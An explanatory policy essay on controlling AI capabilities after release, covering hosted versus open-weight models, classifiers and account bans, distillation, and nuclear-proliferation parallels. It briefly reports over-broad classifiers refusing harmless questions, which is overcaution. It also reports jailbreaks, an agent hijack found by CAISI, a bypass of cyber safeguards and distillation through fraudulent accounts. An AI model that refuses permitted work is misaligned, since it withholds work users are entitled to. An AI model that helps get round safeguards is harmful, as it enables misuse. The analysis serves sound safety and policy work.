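# Keeping control of powerful AI capabilities after release: safeguards, bypasses and catch-up by others

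## What release means and which controls survive it

An AI company can release a model by running it on its own computers and letting people use it over the internet, or by publishing it for anyone to download. This choice determines what the company, or a government pressuring it, can still do when somebody later finds a problem.

In the summer of 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, producing an attack that could take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with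 US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Nobody had to install anything because the product runs on OpenAI's servers.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 for download, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required round of "toxicity testing", according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Several people had already made copies, and they put the model back on GitHub and Hugging Face, the sites Microsoft had removed it from, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment*. Microsoft deleted the model over a skipped test and not a known danger, but if the test had found something serious, the company could not have deleted those copies.

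A company that hosts its model can still fix the safeguards after release, but hosting does not guarantee a same-day fix. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and sent in more than a dozen detailed reports. The work included meetings about once a week, and some of the reports led OpenAI to retrain parts of its filtering system.

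### Weights, hosting and safeguards

Someone who downloads a model gets a file of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. The weights of a hosted model, such as ChatGPT, stay on servers run by its developer or a partner company. Users reach the model over the internet, so the developer can change or withdraw their access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. The common label "open source" overstates how open these models are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. Control depends on the weights because they are enough to repurpose the model.

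A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse requests for malware or banning the account of somebody who keeps asking. Another safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It might, for instance, block an answer about growing a dangerous virus before the user sees it. Because the classifier is separate from the model, the developer can retrain it without retraining the model. For Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, the biology classifier works from written rules about what to allow and block. After launch, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting those rules, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier so that it would let more harmless questions through.

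Classifiers flag harmless questions because many of the abilities at issue are dual-use, meaning they serve both protective and harmful ends. For example, a program's maintainer needs to find flaws in it to repair them, and a thief needs to find the same flaws to break in. The wording of a request often doesn't show which of them is asking. Classifiers can still flag few requests on average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that first runs a detector that needs little compute, then a stronger check, and that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. But an average over all users is little guide to how often a classifier flags a virologist or a security engineer, whose ordinary work resembles what it is meant to stop. Anthropic has acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

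A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a chatbot that refuses to write malware may comply when the user rewords the request. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker who finds one can ask a hundred different questions about dangerous pathogens without needing a new jailbreak for each. Universal jailbreaks are more serious, and testers mostly look for them.

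### From secrecy to free download

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, did much to establish the idea that release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from systems that nobody outside the developer can access to systems whose components are all public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses seven, but five are enough for discussing control.

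The most closed form of access is internal use, where only the developer's own staff can run the model. The developer can also give access to selected partners. OpenAI, for example, gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. A larger group is verified users, who have shown who they are and perhaps why they need the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want public bodies to set these conditions, with checks that tighten as models grow more capable. Public hosted access is open to more or less anyone who signs up, and the most open form is downloadable weights.

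The table below shows how the main controls apply at each of these steps. It assumes that partners and verified users access the model through someone else's servers. A partner who receives the weights belongs in the last column, because the only remaining controls are a contract and the partner's own security.

| Control | Internal use | Selected partners | Verified users | Public hosted access | Downloadable weights |
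|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of use | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Classifiers | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost: the holder can switch them off |
| Account bans | Kept | Kept | Kept | Weaker: banned users open new accounts | Lost |
| Identity checks | Kept | Kept | Kept, though some fraud gets through | Weak | Possible at the moment of download, lost when a copy changes hands |
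| Updates | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost: each holder decides whether to install them |
| Withdrawal | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost: websites can delete the files, but copies remain |

Access widens gradually from left to right, but developers lose most of their control at a single step, when they publish the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says this permanently removes their options to monitor use, control access, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain add that a developer's safety tests also become outdated, because a year later people may be running a descendant of the tested model that strangers have retrained, compressed or merged with another model.

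These distinctions are less clear in practice than in the table. Some hosted models let customers retrain them through an online service, which creates weaknesses that ordinary access does not, although the host can still notice misuse and cut the customer off. Some developers give weights only to approved applicants, but Solaiman calls this an unreliable technical barrier because researchers share things with colleagues. When a host withdraws a model, users keep the answers and code they have already taken from it.

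Someone who downloads a model may still be unable to misuse it. The largest models need expensive hardware. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can run their own classifiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when GitHub or Hugging Face removes a model, this deters many casual wrongdoers. These obstacles do little to stop a motivated person who has a copy.

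The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to put safeguards in place before anyone downloads it. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that could be misused. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when the threat is someone retraining the model for harm, removing harmful training examples is ten times as effective as adding defences after training. Filtering the data this way may also remove some useful abilities, which is hard to avoid when a capability is dual-use.

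Some users prefer open weights because the developer can't control them after release. AISI's list of the benefits of open weights includes a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue, and the ability to keep private data on site. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that publishing the weights of some models could enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, but that keeping others closed could hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

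### Three ways to lose control of a capability

The table shows what a developer can do with its own model. Governments usually have the broader concern of whether a given capability, such as breaking into computer networks, is in the wrong hands. Even if a developer does everything right with its own servers, that can still happen when someone bypasses the safeguards, copies the model, or develops the capability independently.

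In a bypass, the attacker gets the developer's model, running on the developer's servers, to do something it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, though the best-defended systems took far more effort to jailbreak.

Model weights can be copied through open download, leaks or theft. Open downloads come with a licence, but it is a weak constraint. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military projects, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Weights can also leak before a planned release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights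 as of December 2025. However, a successful thief has every reason to keep quiet, and the report warns that AI data centres may not be able to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Distillation is a looser kind of copying, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gains some of its ability without obtaining its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. The company also tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters most often used those routes to get access, which is why the table does not give identity checks a clean score even for verified users. Anthropic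 competes with the firms it accuses and supports chip export controls, and the number of exchanges does not show how much ability was transferred. But it also argues, and this is hard to dispute, that there is no particular reason to expect a distilled model to inherit the original's safeguards, and that it certainly does not come with the original's classifiers.

Other developers can build the same capability without any access to the original model. AISI points out that the cost of building a system with any fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. A capability that only one company can afford to build today will therefore become affordable to many. Each new developer decides for itself which safeguards to use, and some will publish the weights. Open-weight models are already only months behind the leading closed ones.

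A patch to the AI system deals only with bypass. In the summer of 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour and routed blocked requests to a different model, Opus 4.8. These changes affected only what people could get from Anthropic's servers, so they would not have restricted a stolen copy of the weights, a rival's model trained on Claude's answers, or a model somebody else built from scratch. Patches also usually come after a bypass has been found, because developers need specific examples of failure to train against, and attackers keep finding new ones.

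The other routes need different remedies. Better physical and computer security helps against theft, and detecting coordinated accounts helps against distillation. A single company can do very little about independent development, so the remaining option is to use the time before it happens to prepare. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between society learning that a capability is coming and that capability becoming widely available.

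### Two patching races

Much of that preparation is also called patching, which confuses discussions of AI and hacking because the word covers two different tasks. A developer can patch its AI system against jailbreaks for every user at once, because the model runs on the developer's own servers. Patching the world's software against attacks that AI makes easier falls to others, since the AI company does not own the browsers, databases or hospital booking systems that need repair.

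A zero-day is a software flaw its maintainers do not yet know about, such as a hole in a browser that an intruder has found but the browser's maker has not. Suppose the maker learns of the hole and publishes a fix, and a hospital installs it three weeks later. Those three weeks are the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. An attack on the hospital through that hole during the gap is an n-day exploit, meaning an attack on a flaw that is already known or fixed but not yet patched everywhere. A model that is good at reading code can help attackers with both zero-days and n-days, and it can help maintainers too.

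Blocking jailbreaks is separate from fixing software flaws. When Anthropic retrained the Fable 5 classifier, it did not fix any browser flaws. Once a browser maker fixes a flaw and users install the fix, no attacker can use that flaw against them, even with a downloaded model stripped of all its safeguards. When a model's weights are open, the developer cannot block new jailbreaks because the copies are out of its reach, and fixing software flaws becomes more urgent.

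While safeguards on the leading models hold up reasonably well and nobody else has an equivalent, defenders can use those models to look for software flaws before most attackers can. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for this preparation. Patching jailbreaks helps protect that time, but it has little lasting benefit if nobody fixes the software flaws meanwhile.

ChatGPT Agent was an unusually easy case on both counts. CAISI's attack chained ordinary software flaws to a weakness in the AI, and OpenAI ran the whole product, so it could fix everything in a day. The hospital, by contrast, has to wait for its supplier to write a fix and then find a night when it can take the booking system down.

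## Theory: what delay buys and when restriction helps

A hospital waiting for a security fix benefits from every month in which attackers lack a model that is good at finding software flaws. A developer or government can delay attackers by restricting access to such a model, but only for a time, because models of any given ability keep getting cheaper to build and run. Theoretical work mostly concerns how long a restriction can last and whether attackers or defenders benefit more when it ends.

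### Why restrictions wear out

Training an AI system to recognise pictures with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute such falls to cheaper hardware and to better algorithms, which need fewer calculations for the same result. In their model, hardware price performance (f_h) converts dollars into calculations, and algorithmic efficiency (f_a) converts calculations into performance. An investment of i dollars therefore buys performance p = f_a(f_h(i)), and both functions rise over time.

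This has two effects. A given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year, so the developers who were already ahead advance too (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues imagine a large AI company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some dangerous ability. The large company trains one first, then the firm, and finally the individual, by which time the large company has a much better model.

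The access effect is fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If hardware prices stayed the same, matching a $100 million training run would cost about $17 million a year later and under $3 million a year after that.

Training costs determine who can build a model, but misusing one only requires running it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. Extending the trend to other tasks, such as breaking into a network, is an assumption, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks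 an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

The rate at which prices fall also varies from test to test. Roodman and Bye found falls of 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) differ even within mathematics, at about 24-fold on one set of problems and 3-fold on another. Prices also fall fastest at the start, at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given level of performance, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. This is a problem for anyone relying on high prices to keep a capability scarce, because the steepest drop comes just as defenders are starting to prepare.

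Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. After adjusting for quality, the posted prices of AI services roughly halved each year, which would leave the $1,000 task at about $480 after one year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate more text to work through a problem and customers pay for that text. The estimates probably differ partly because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest option. An attacker would also look for the cheapest option, which is a reason to take the faster rate seriously. But a long hacking operation is more like the completed tasks, whose price Zhu found to be flat, than like an exam question.

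People can also get more out of a model without retraining it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call these improvements "non-model gains" and describe several kinds:

- Inference gain comes from letting the model run for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on some prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.
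- Systems gain comes from the tools and software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a zero-day.
- Asset gain comes from special resources that the developer never had, such as a government's classified data on software flaws.

These gains weaken rules that apply only to the model, such as a requirement to test it for dangerous abilities before release. The developer may test the model honestly and still miss what somebody achieves a year later with better tools. Once the design of those tools is public, it spreads freely, even if the model doesn't. Running weaker open-weight models for longer also helps them match closed ones, so an attacker may not need to jailbreak anything. This costs more, but if Roodman and Bye's rate applied, a task that needed ten times as much computation would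 be affordable within a year. Goemans and colleagues still think testing and restricting models matters, partly because a better underlying model often makes the added tools more useful. They also want governments to pay attention to the surrounding systems, the companies and the cloud services.

### When the leaders' advantage protects others

The performance effect gives some reason for optimism. If the leading companies always have better models than everyone else, defenders who use those models can stay ahead of attackers with weaker ones.

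Pilz and colleagues list several circumstances in which this fails. One is a performance ceiling, where further improvement stops being useful. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the best developer has almost no room to stay ahead. A leader at the ceiling can still run more copies of its model, which helps if defence means checking a lot of code. Extra copies help less in a field that favours attack. A defender with a very good protein model may be unable to find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a slightly worse model.

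The leader also loses its advantage at once if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. Some dangerous capabilities may not appear first in the most expensive models. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power that training GPT-3 did. A government that watched only the largest training runs would miss a dangerous biological model of that size.

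Pilz and colleagues warn that even when defence is possible, the leading companies may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them, and that some tools would need access to sensitive networks or private messages.

### When publication helps attackers

Scientists debated whether to publish dangerous findings long before there were concerns about releasing model weights. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for deciding whether publication would help attackers more than defenders.

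Publication helps attackers less if they would have made the discovery themselves or learned it from each other, or if they can't use it. It therefore most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a result but not to find it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researchers release. A new idea mainly helps experts, working code helps people with less skill, and model weights help those who couldn't afford to train the model. For an expensive model, that last group includes nearly everyone, although it shrinks as training gets cheaper.

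Researchers often defend publication by arguing that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because, if every group accepted it, they would all publish. They want researchers to consider which decision they would like the whole field to make. This approach seems right as a basis for professional norms or law, but it is much less useful for predicting what one company's restraint will achieve, since a rival may still release an equivalent model next month.

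Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, if a good solution exists, and if they can get it to the people who need it. Software flaws fit these conditions well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in the locks of large buildings, which a researcher published in 2003 and which let anyone with an ordinary key work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locking system in each building. Some viruses are even harder to defend against, because nobody knows how to make a vaccine. Nuclear research is an extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

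Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason that AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that. This worry was reasonable in 2020, when the debate was about models that generate text and speech. But a model that finds software flaws threatens the systems that are easiest to repair. Their framework therefore supports a more permissive policy for models that can hack than for models that can design pathogens, as long as the repairs reach people in time.

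### What happens when both sides invest more

Cheaper AI lets both attackers and defenders do more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and examines what happens as both investments grow together.

In the cases Garfinkel and Dafoe model, growth first favours the attacker and later the defender. Their simplest example is a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is of little use because an invader can go around it, so completing the wall far more than doubles its protection. They compare this with France's Maginot Line, which the German army avoided in the Second World War by attacking where the fortifications stopped.

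Software has a similar pattern, as the two explain more briefly in War on the Rocks. At first, better search mostly helps attackers find flaws that defenders have missed. Eventually the defenders find everything there is to find. Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the maintainers immediately fix each one they find, and each side has the same independent chance of finding any given flaw:

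- With a 10% chance, the attacker can expect to find 9 flaws that the maintainers missed.
- With a 50% chance, the number rises to 25.
- With a 90% chance, it falls back to 9, because the maintainers have fixed nearly all of them.

Giving both sides a better model at once could therefore make the program less safe, even if a still better model would later make it safer. This is a good argument for giving defenders the better model first. If the maintainers find 90% of the flaws while the attacker still finds only 10%, the attacker has about one flaw left to exploit. When the attacker catches up, the number rises to 9, but it never reaches 25. Two sides with similar models would probably find many of the same flaws, which would leave the attacker with fewer than this example suggests. However, the example also ignores the time maintainers take to write fixes and users take to install them,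 which would leave the attacker with more.

Not every contest ends in the defender's favour. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern, although defence against swarms of drones might. Defenders gain the advantage in the later stage only if they can cover every point an attacker could choose, which is conceivable for a finite piece of software but much harder to imagine for all possible pathogens.

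### Using the adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely would fail and would threaten people's freedom. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Frontier models need enormous computing clusters, which governments can track. But someone who wants to attack a power grid only needs a model good enough for the job, and such a model gets cheaper every year.

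Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She estimated that an AI capability that first needs a world-class computing cluster often needs only a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives a later estimate of a year or less.

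Toner would rather focus on lengthening the adaptation buffer and using it well. Companies can delay when a capability becomes widely available, for example by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can give earlier warning of it, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Toner supports both, so she disagrees with advocates of restriction largely about whether restriction is the whole plan or a way to gain time.

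*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what people could do with that time, dividing adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive to attempt, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does. For attacks on critical infrastructure, the paper's examples include international agreements on prosecution, better tools for defending networks, and spare systems with plans for rapid repair. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week would suffer less from a cyberattack, even if it patched its software no faster.

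Bernardi and colleagues add that restrictions on dual-use capabilities also block good uses, and that better adaptation would let society keep more of these uses at the same level of risk.

A serious objection is that some harms have no adequate defence. A society can't patch its population against a new virus the way a browser maker patches a browser. Part of the reply is that societies can adapt in other ways. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests, which may stop an attacker who already knows how to build the virus, and governments can stockpile protective equipment. These measures help, but they are a poor substitute for a vaccine. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare early to restrict capabilities that strongly favour attack, which seems right to the extent that restriction is feasible.

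Training costs fall for these capabilities too, so a restriction that begins with a few large companies would have to cover more and more people, as in Toner's uranium example. None of these works offers a good answer for a capability that is cheap, widespread and impossible to defend against. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years.

### How much a few months are worth

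For harms that have a defence, the value of a delay depends on how fast defenders make repairs. Suppose 10,000 hospitals run booking systems with flaws that a new model can find. Only defenders have the model at first, and attackers get an equivalent L months later. If the hospitals fix half of the remaining exposed systems every h months, the share still exposed when the attackers catch up is 2^(-L/h).

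| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Still exposed after a 4-month lag | Still exposed after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the benefit of delay depends on what people do with it. With slow repairs, extending the lag from four months to seven still leaves 4,500 hospitals exposed. Faster repairs leave 2,500 exposed, even with a four-month lag. If nobody fixes anything, all 10,000 are exposed whenever the attackers arrive, and delay only makes the attacks start later.

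The formula also assumes that the work starts on the first day. If the hospitals fix half of the remaining systems every two months but spend the first two months of a four-month lag arranging access to the model, half of the systems are still exposed when the lag ends. A jailbreak also reduces the time available for repairs, because an attacker who can bypass the leading model's safeguards doesn't have to wait for an equivalent model. The relevant lag is therefore the time until attackers can use the capability by any route, which may be much shorter than the time a rival needs to build it.

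Real repairs probably slow down as well, because hospitals with good technical staff tend to patch first, and some of the rest may be running software whose supplier no longer exists. A longer delay does little for hospitals with such software unless somebody replaces the system. The share of hospitals still unpatched can also understate the risk, because an attacker who wants to cause a crisis may need only a few.

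### What only measurement can settle

The formula can't guide policy until someone measures L and h, and both differ between capabilities. A follower might match a leading model on exam questions within months but take much longer to match it at sustained hacking. A browser maker can update most of its users in days, while the owner of a power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Theory also can't predict how long a determined attacker needs to bypass the safeguards on a hosted model. If a bypass takes an afternoon, a restriction that nominally lasts a year is of little use.

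Garfinkel and Dafoe predict that better search for flaws will eventually favour defenders of software, but their work also leaves open whether a particular program has reached that stage, which depends on how many flaws it still contains. Maintainers can estimate this roughly by having two teams search separately. The more the teams' findings overlap, the fewer flaws probably remain. The estimate can mislead when both teams use the same AI model, because they may miss the same flaws.

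## Historical cases: atomic weapons and dangerous pathogens

Nobody can measure in advance how long a new capability will stay scarce, but historians can measure how long some older technologies did. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. The American government had tried to keep the science, the engineering and the uranium to itself, and was much more successful with some of these than with others.

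### The four-year monopoly

Physicists in many countries understood the principles of the bomb before the American project began, but they didn't know whether anyone could turn those principles into a practical weapon. The bombing of Hiroshima showed everybody that it could be done. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth calls this "the great disclosure" and thinks that any large industrial country could eventually have made a bomb once it knew that one was possible.

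The physicist Henry Smyth wrote the official account of the Manhattan Project, which the government published in August 1945. Some officials wanted the public to understand the new weapon. Those responsible for secrecy also supported publication, because thousands of people had worked on the project and an official account would set a limit on what they could say. The report left out details that would have saved a rival time, including a problem that almost stopped the main plutonium plant from working.

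In 1962, Smyth doubted that either his report or Soviet spying had mattered much compared with the knowledge that a bomb could work, though he had an obvious interest in clearing his report. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, writes that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. If so, the US monopoly might have lasted five or six years without the spies.

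The restriction on uranium hurt the Soviet project more. According to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. But few people had looked for uranium, and it turned out to be reasonably plentiful. Stalin sent prospectors across Central Asia, took industrial equipment from Eastern Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of a very poor population.

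Most American forecasts overestimated how long the Soviets would take to build an atomic bomb. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who knew less about the industrial side, guessed in 1946 that it would take five years. CIA analysts settled on mid-1953 as the most likely date, and Burr notes that they repeated it on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test.

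Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to get the bomb. Groves was right about the obstacles but didn't foresee how far Stalin would go to overcome them. Forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb". The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953, so the CIA's predicted date was four years too late for a first test but about right for an arsenal. Gordin sees the same two problems in forecasts of advanced AI, where companies hold the private information and people disagree about what they are predicting.

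The United States used some of the four years to prepare. In 1947 the army's chief of staff told the air force to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests, and an interim version was running routinely by the spring of 1949. That September, one of the system's aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific, which is how the United States learned of the Soviet test. The United States also proposed international control of atomic energy, in the Baruch Plan, but the proposal failed.

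### Designing a bomb from published sources

In 1964 Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a bomb using only published information. A third joined a year later, and one of the first two left in 1966. The laboratory wanted to know how hard the task would be for the "Nth country", the next country to try to get nuclear weapons. It let the physicists communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give away a secret. By April 1967 they had a complete design, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

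Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks that many people go too far when they cite this as proof that nuclear secrets were already worthless. Censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation, and what remains includes a warning that confidence in the expected size of the explosion was "unwarranted". The best evidence in the design's favour was one participant's recollection, decades later, that a senior weapons designer named James Frank had compared it to the Hiroshima bomb.

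The documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 somewhat strengthen the case. Frank told government audiences in 1967 and 1968 that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. But nobody built the bomb, and the details needed to check these statements are still secret. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

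Even with a perfect design, most of the work of building a weapon would have remained. According to the experiment's report, a reactor and processing plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people.

The American government nevertheless kept trying to protect designs. In March 1979 it asked a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author, Howard Morland, said all his information came from unclassified sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) blocked the article. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb without advanced industry and skilled scientists, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. The magazine's side argued that other countries would eventually get the bomb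 anyway. Warren replied that time can be very important, and pointed out that Hitler's V-weapons had arrived too late to change the war.

The block lasted only months. Physicists at another government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the same information. The government classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then printed a letter from a member of the public explaining the secret. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The lawsuit probably brought the information to more readers than the magazine could have reached.

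### The Khan network

In the early 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Enrichment concentrates the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, and Urenco did it with centrifuges, machines that spin at very high speed. In December 1975 Khan left for Pakistan with copied centrifuge blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers, which were more useful than a bomb design. According to Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s, so it took roughly ten years even with the stolen plans and supplier list.

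The Dutch authorities suspected Khan early on, but American intelligence officials, who wanted to watch what he did, twice persuaded them not to arrest him. From the late 1980s he sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea.

Libya bought more from Khan's network than any other customer but gained the least. It paid at least $100 million for centrifuges, parts and a bomb design, and planned a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. Much of the equipment barely left its packing crates because Libya lacked the people and institutions to use it, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023). American and British agents had also infiltrated the network. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

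Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's sales slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. His customers bought incomplete plans for a centrifuge that was hard to build. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its version, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges themselves took two years on average. Because the customers all used the same parts, intelligence agencies could also track their purchases.

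This argument explains Libya well but is weaker for Iran. Without Khan, Iran might have built a simpler centrifuge sooner, or it might never have built one. It has since developed at least ten models and enriched thousands of kilograms of material. North Korea chose a better design than Iran's and soon made the parts itself. However, its first nuclear test used plutonium, which did not come from Khan's centrifuges.

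### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There were nine in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). The basic physics has been public for 80 years, so secrecy about it can't be why there are so few.

This is in large part because a bomb needs fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Acton estimates in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that developing the means to enrich a meaningful amount of uranium costs at least a few hundred million dollars. When he wrote, about 110 countries could make some components of nuclear facilities, but only 14 operated enrichment plants. Governments own or license these plants, and the few countries that sell the technology can attach conditions to the sale.

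Inspectors can also count fissile material. The uranium that enters an enrichment plant must leave as product or waste, so they can compare what went in with what came out and look for a shortfall. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept such inspections. Inspectors can raise the alarm early enough for other governments to react, though they can't physically stop a government from building a bomb.

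Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, disputes how much the physical barrier still matters. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that better engineering and manufacturing tools had removed the barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that most of them, including Italy and Sweden, then chose not to build weapons because they valued their alliances and trade more, and that many had come to see not having nuclear weapons as part of being a responsible country.

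Kemp and Acton may both be right about different periods. Scarce technology could have held back most countries until the 1970s, and by then the treaty gave newly capable countries a reason to stop. If so, restricting the technology was worthwhile even though it eventually stopped working. But political restraint depends on having something to lose. Sweden would have risked its relations with most of the world by building a bomb, whereas a criminal group that wants to hack hospitals has no such relations to protect.

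### Pathogens and the limits of redaction

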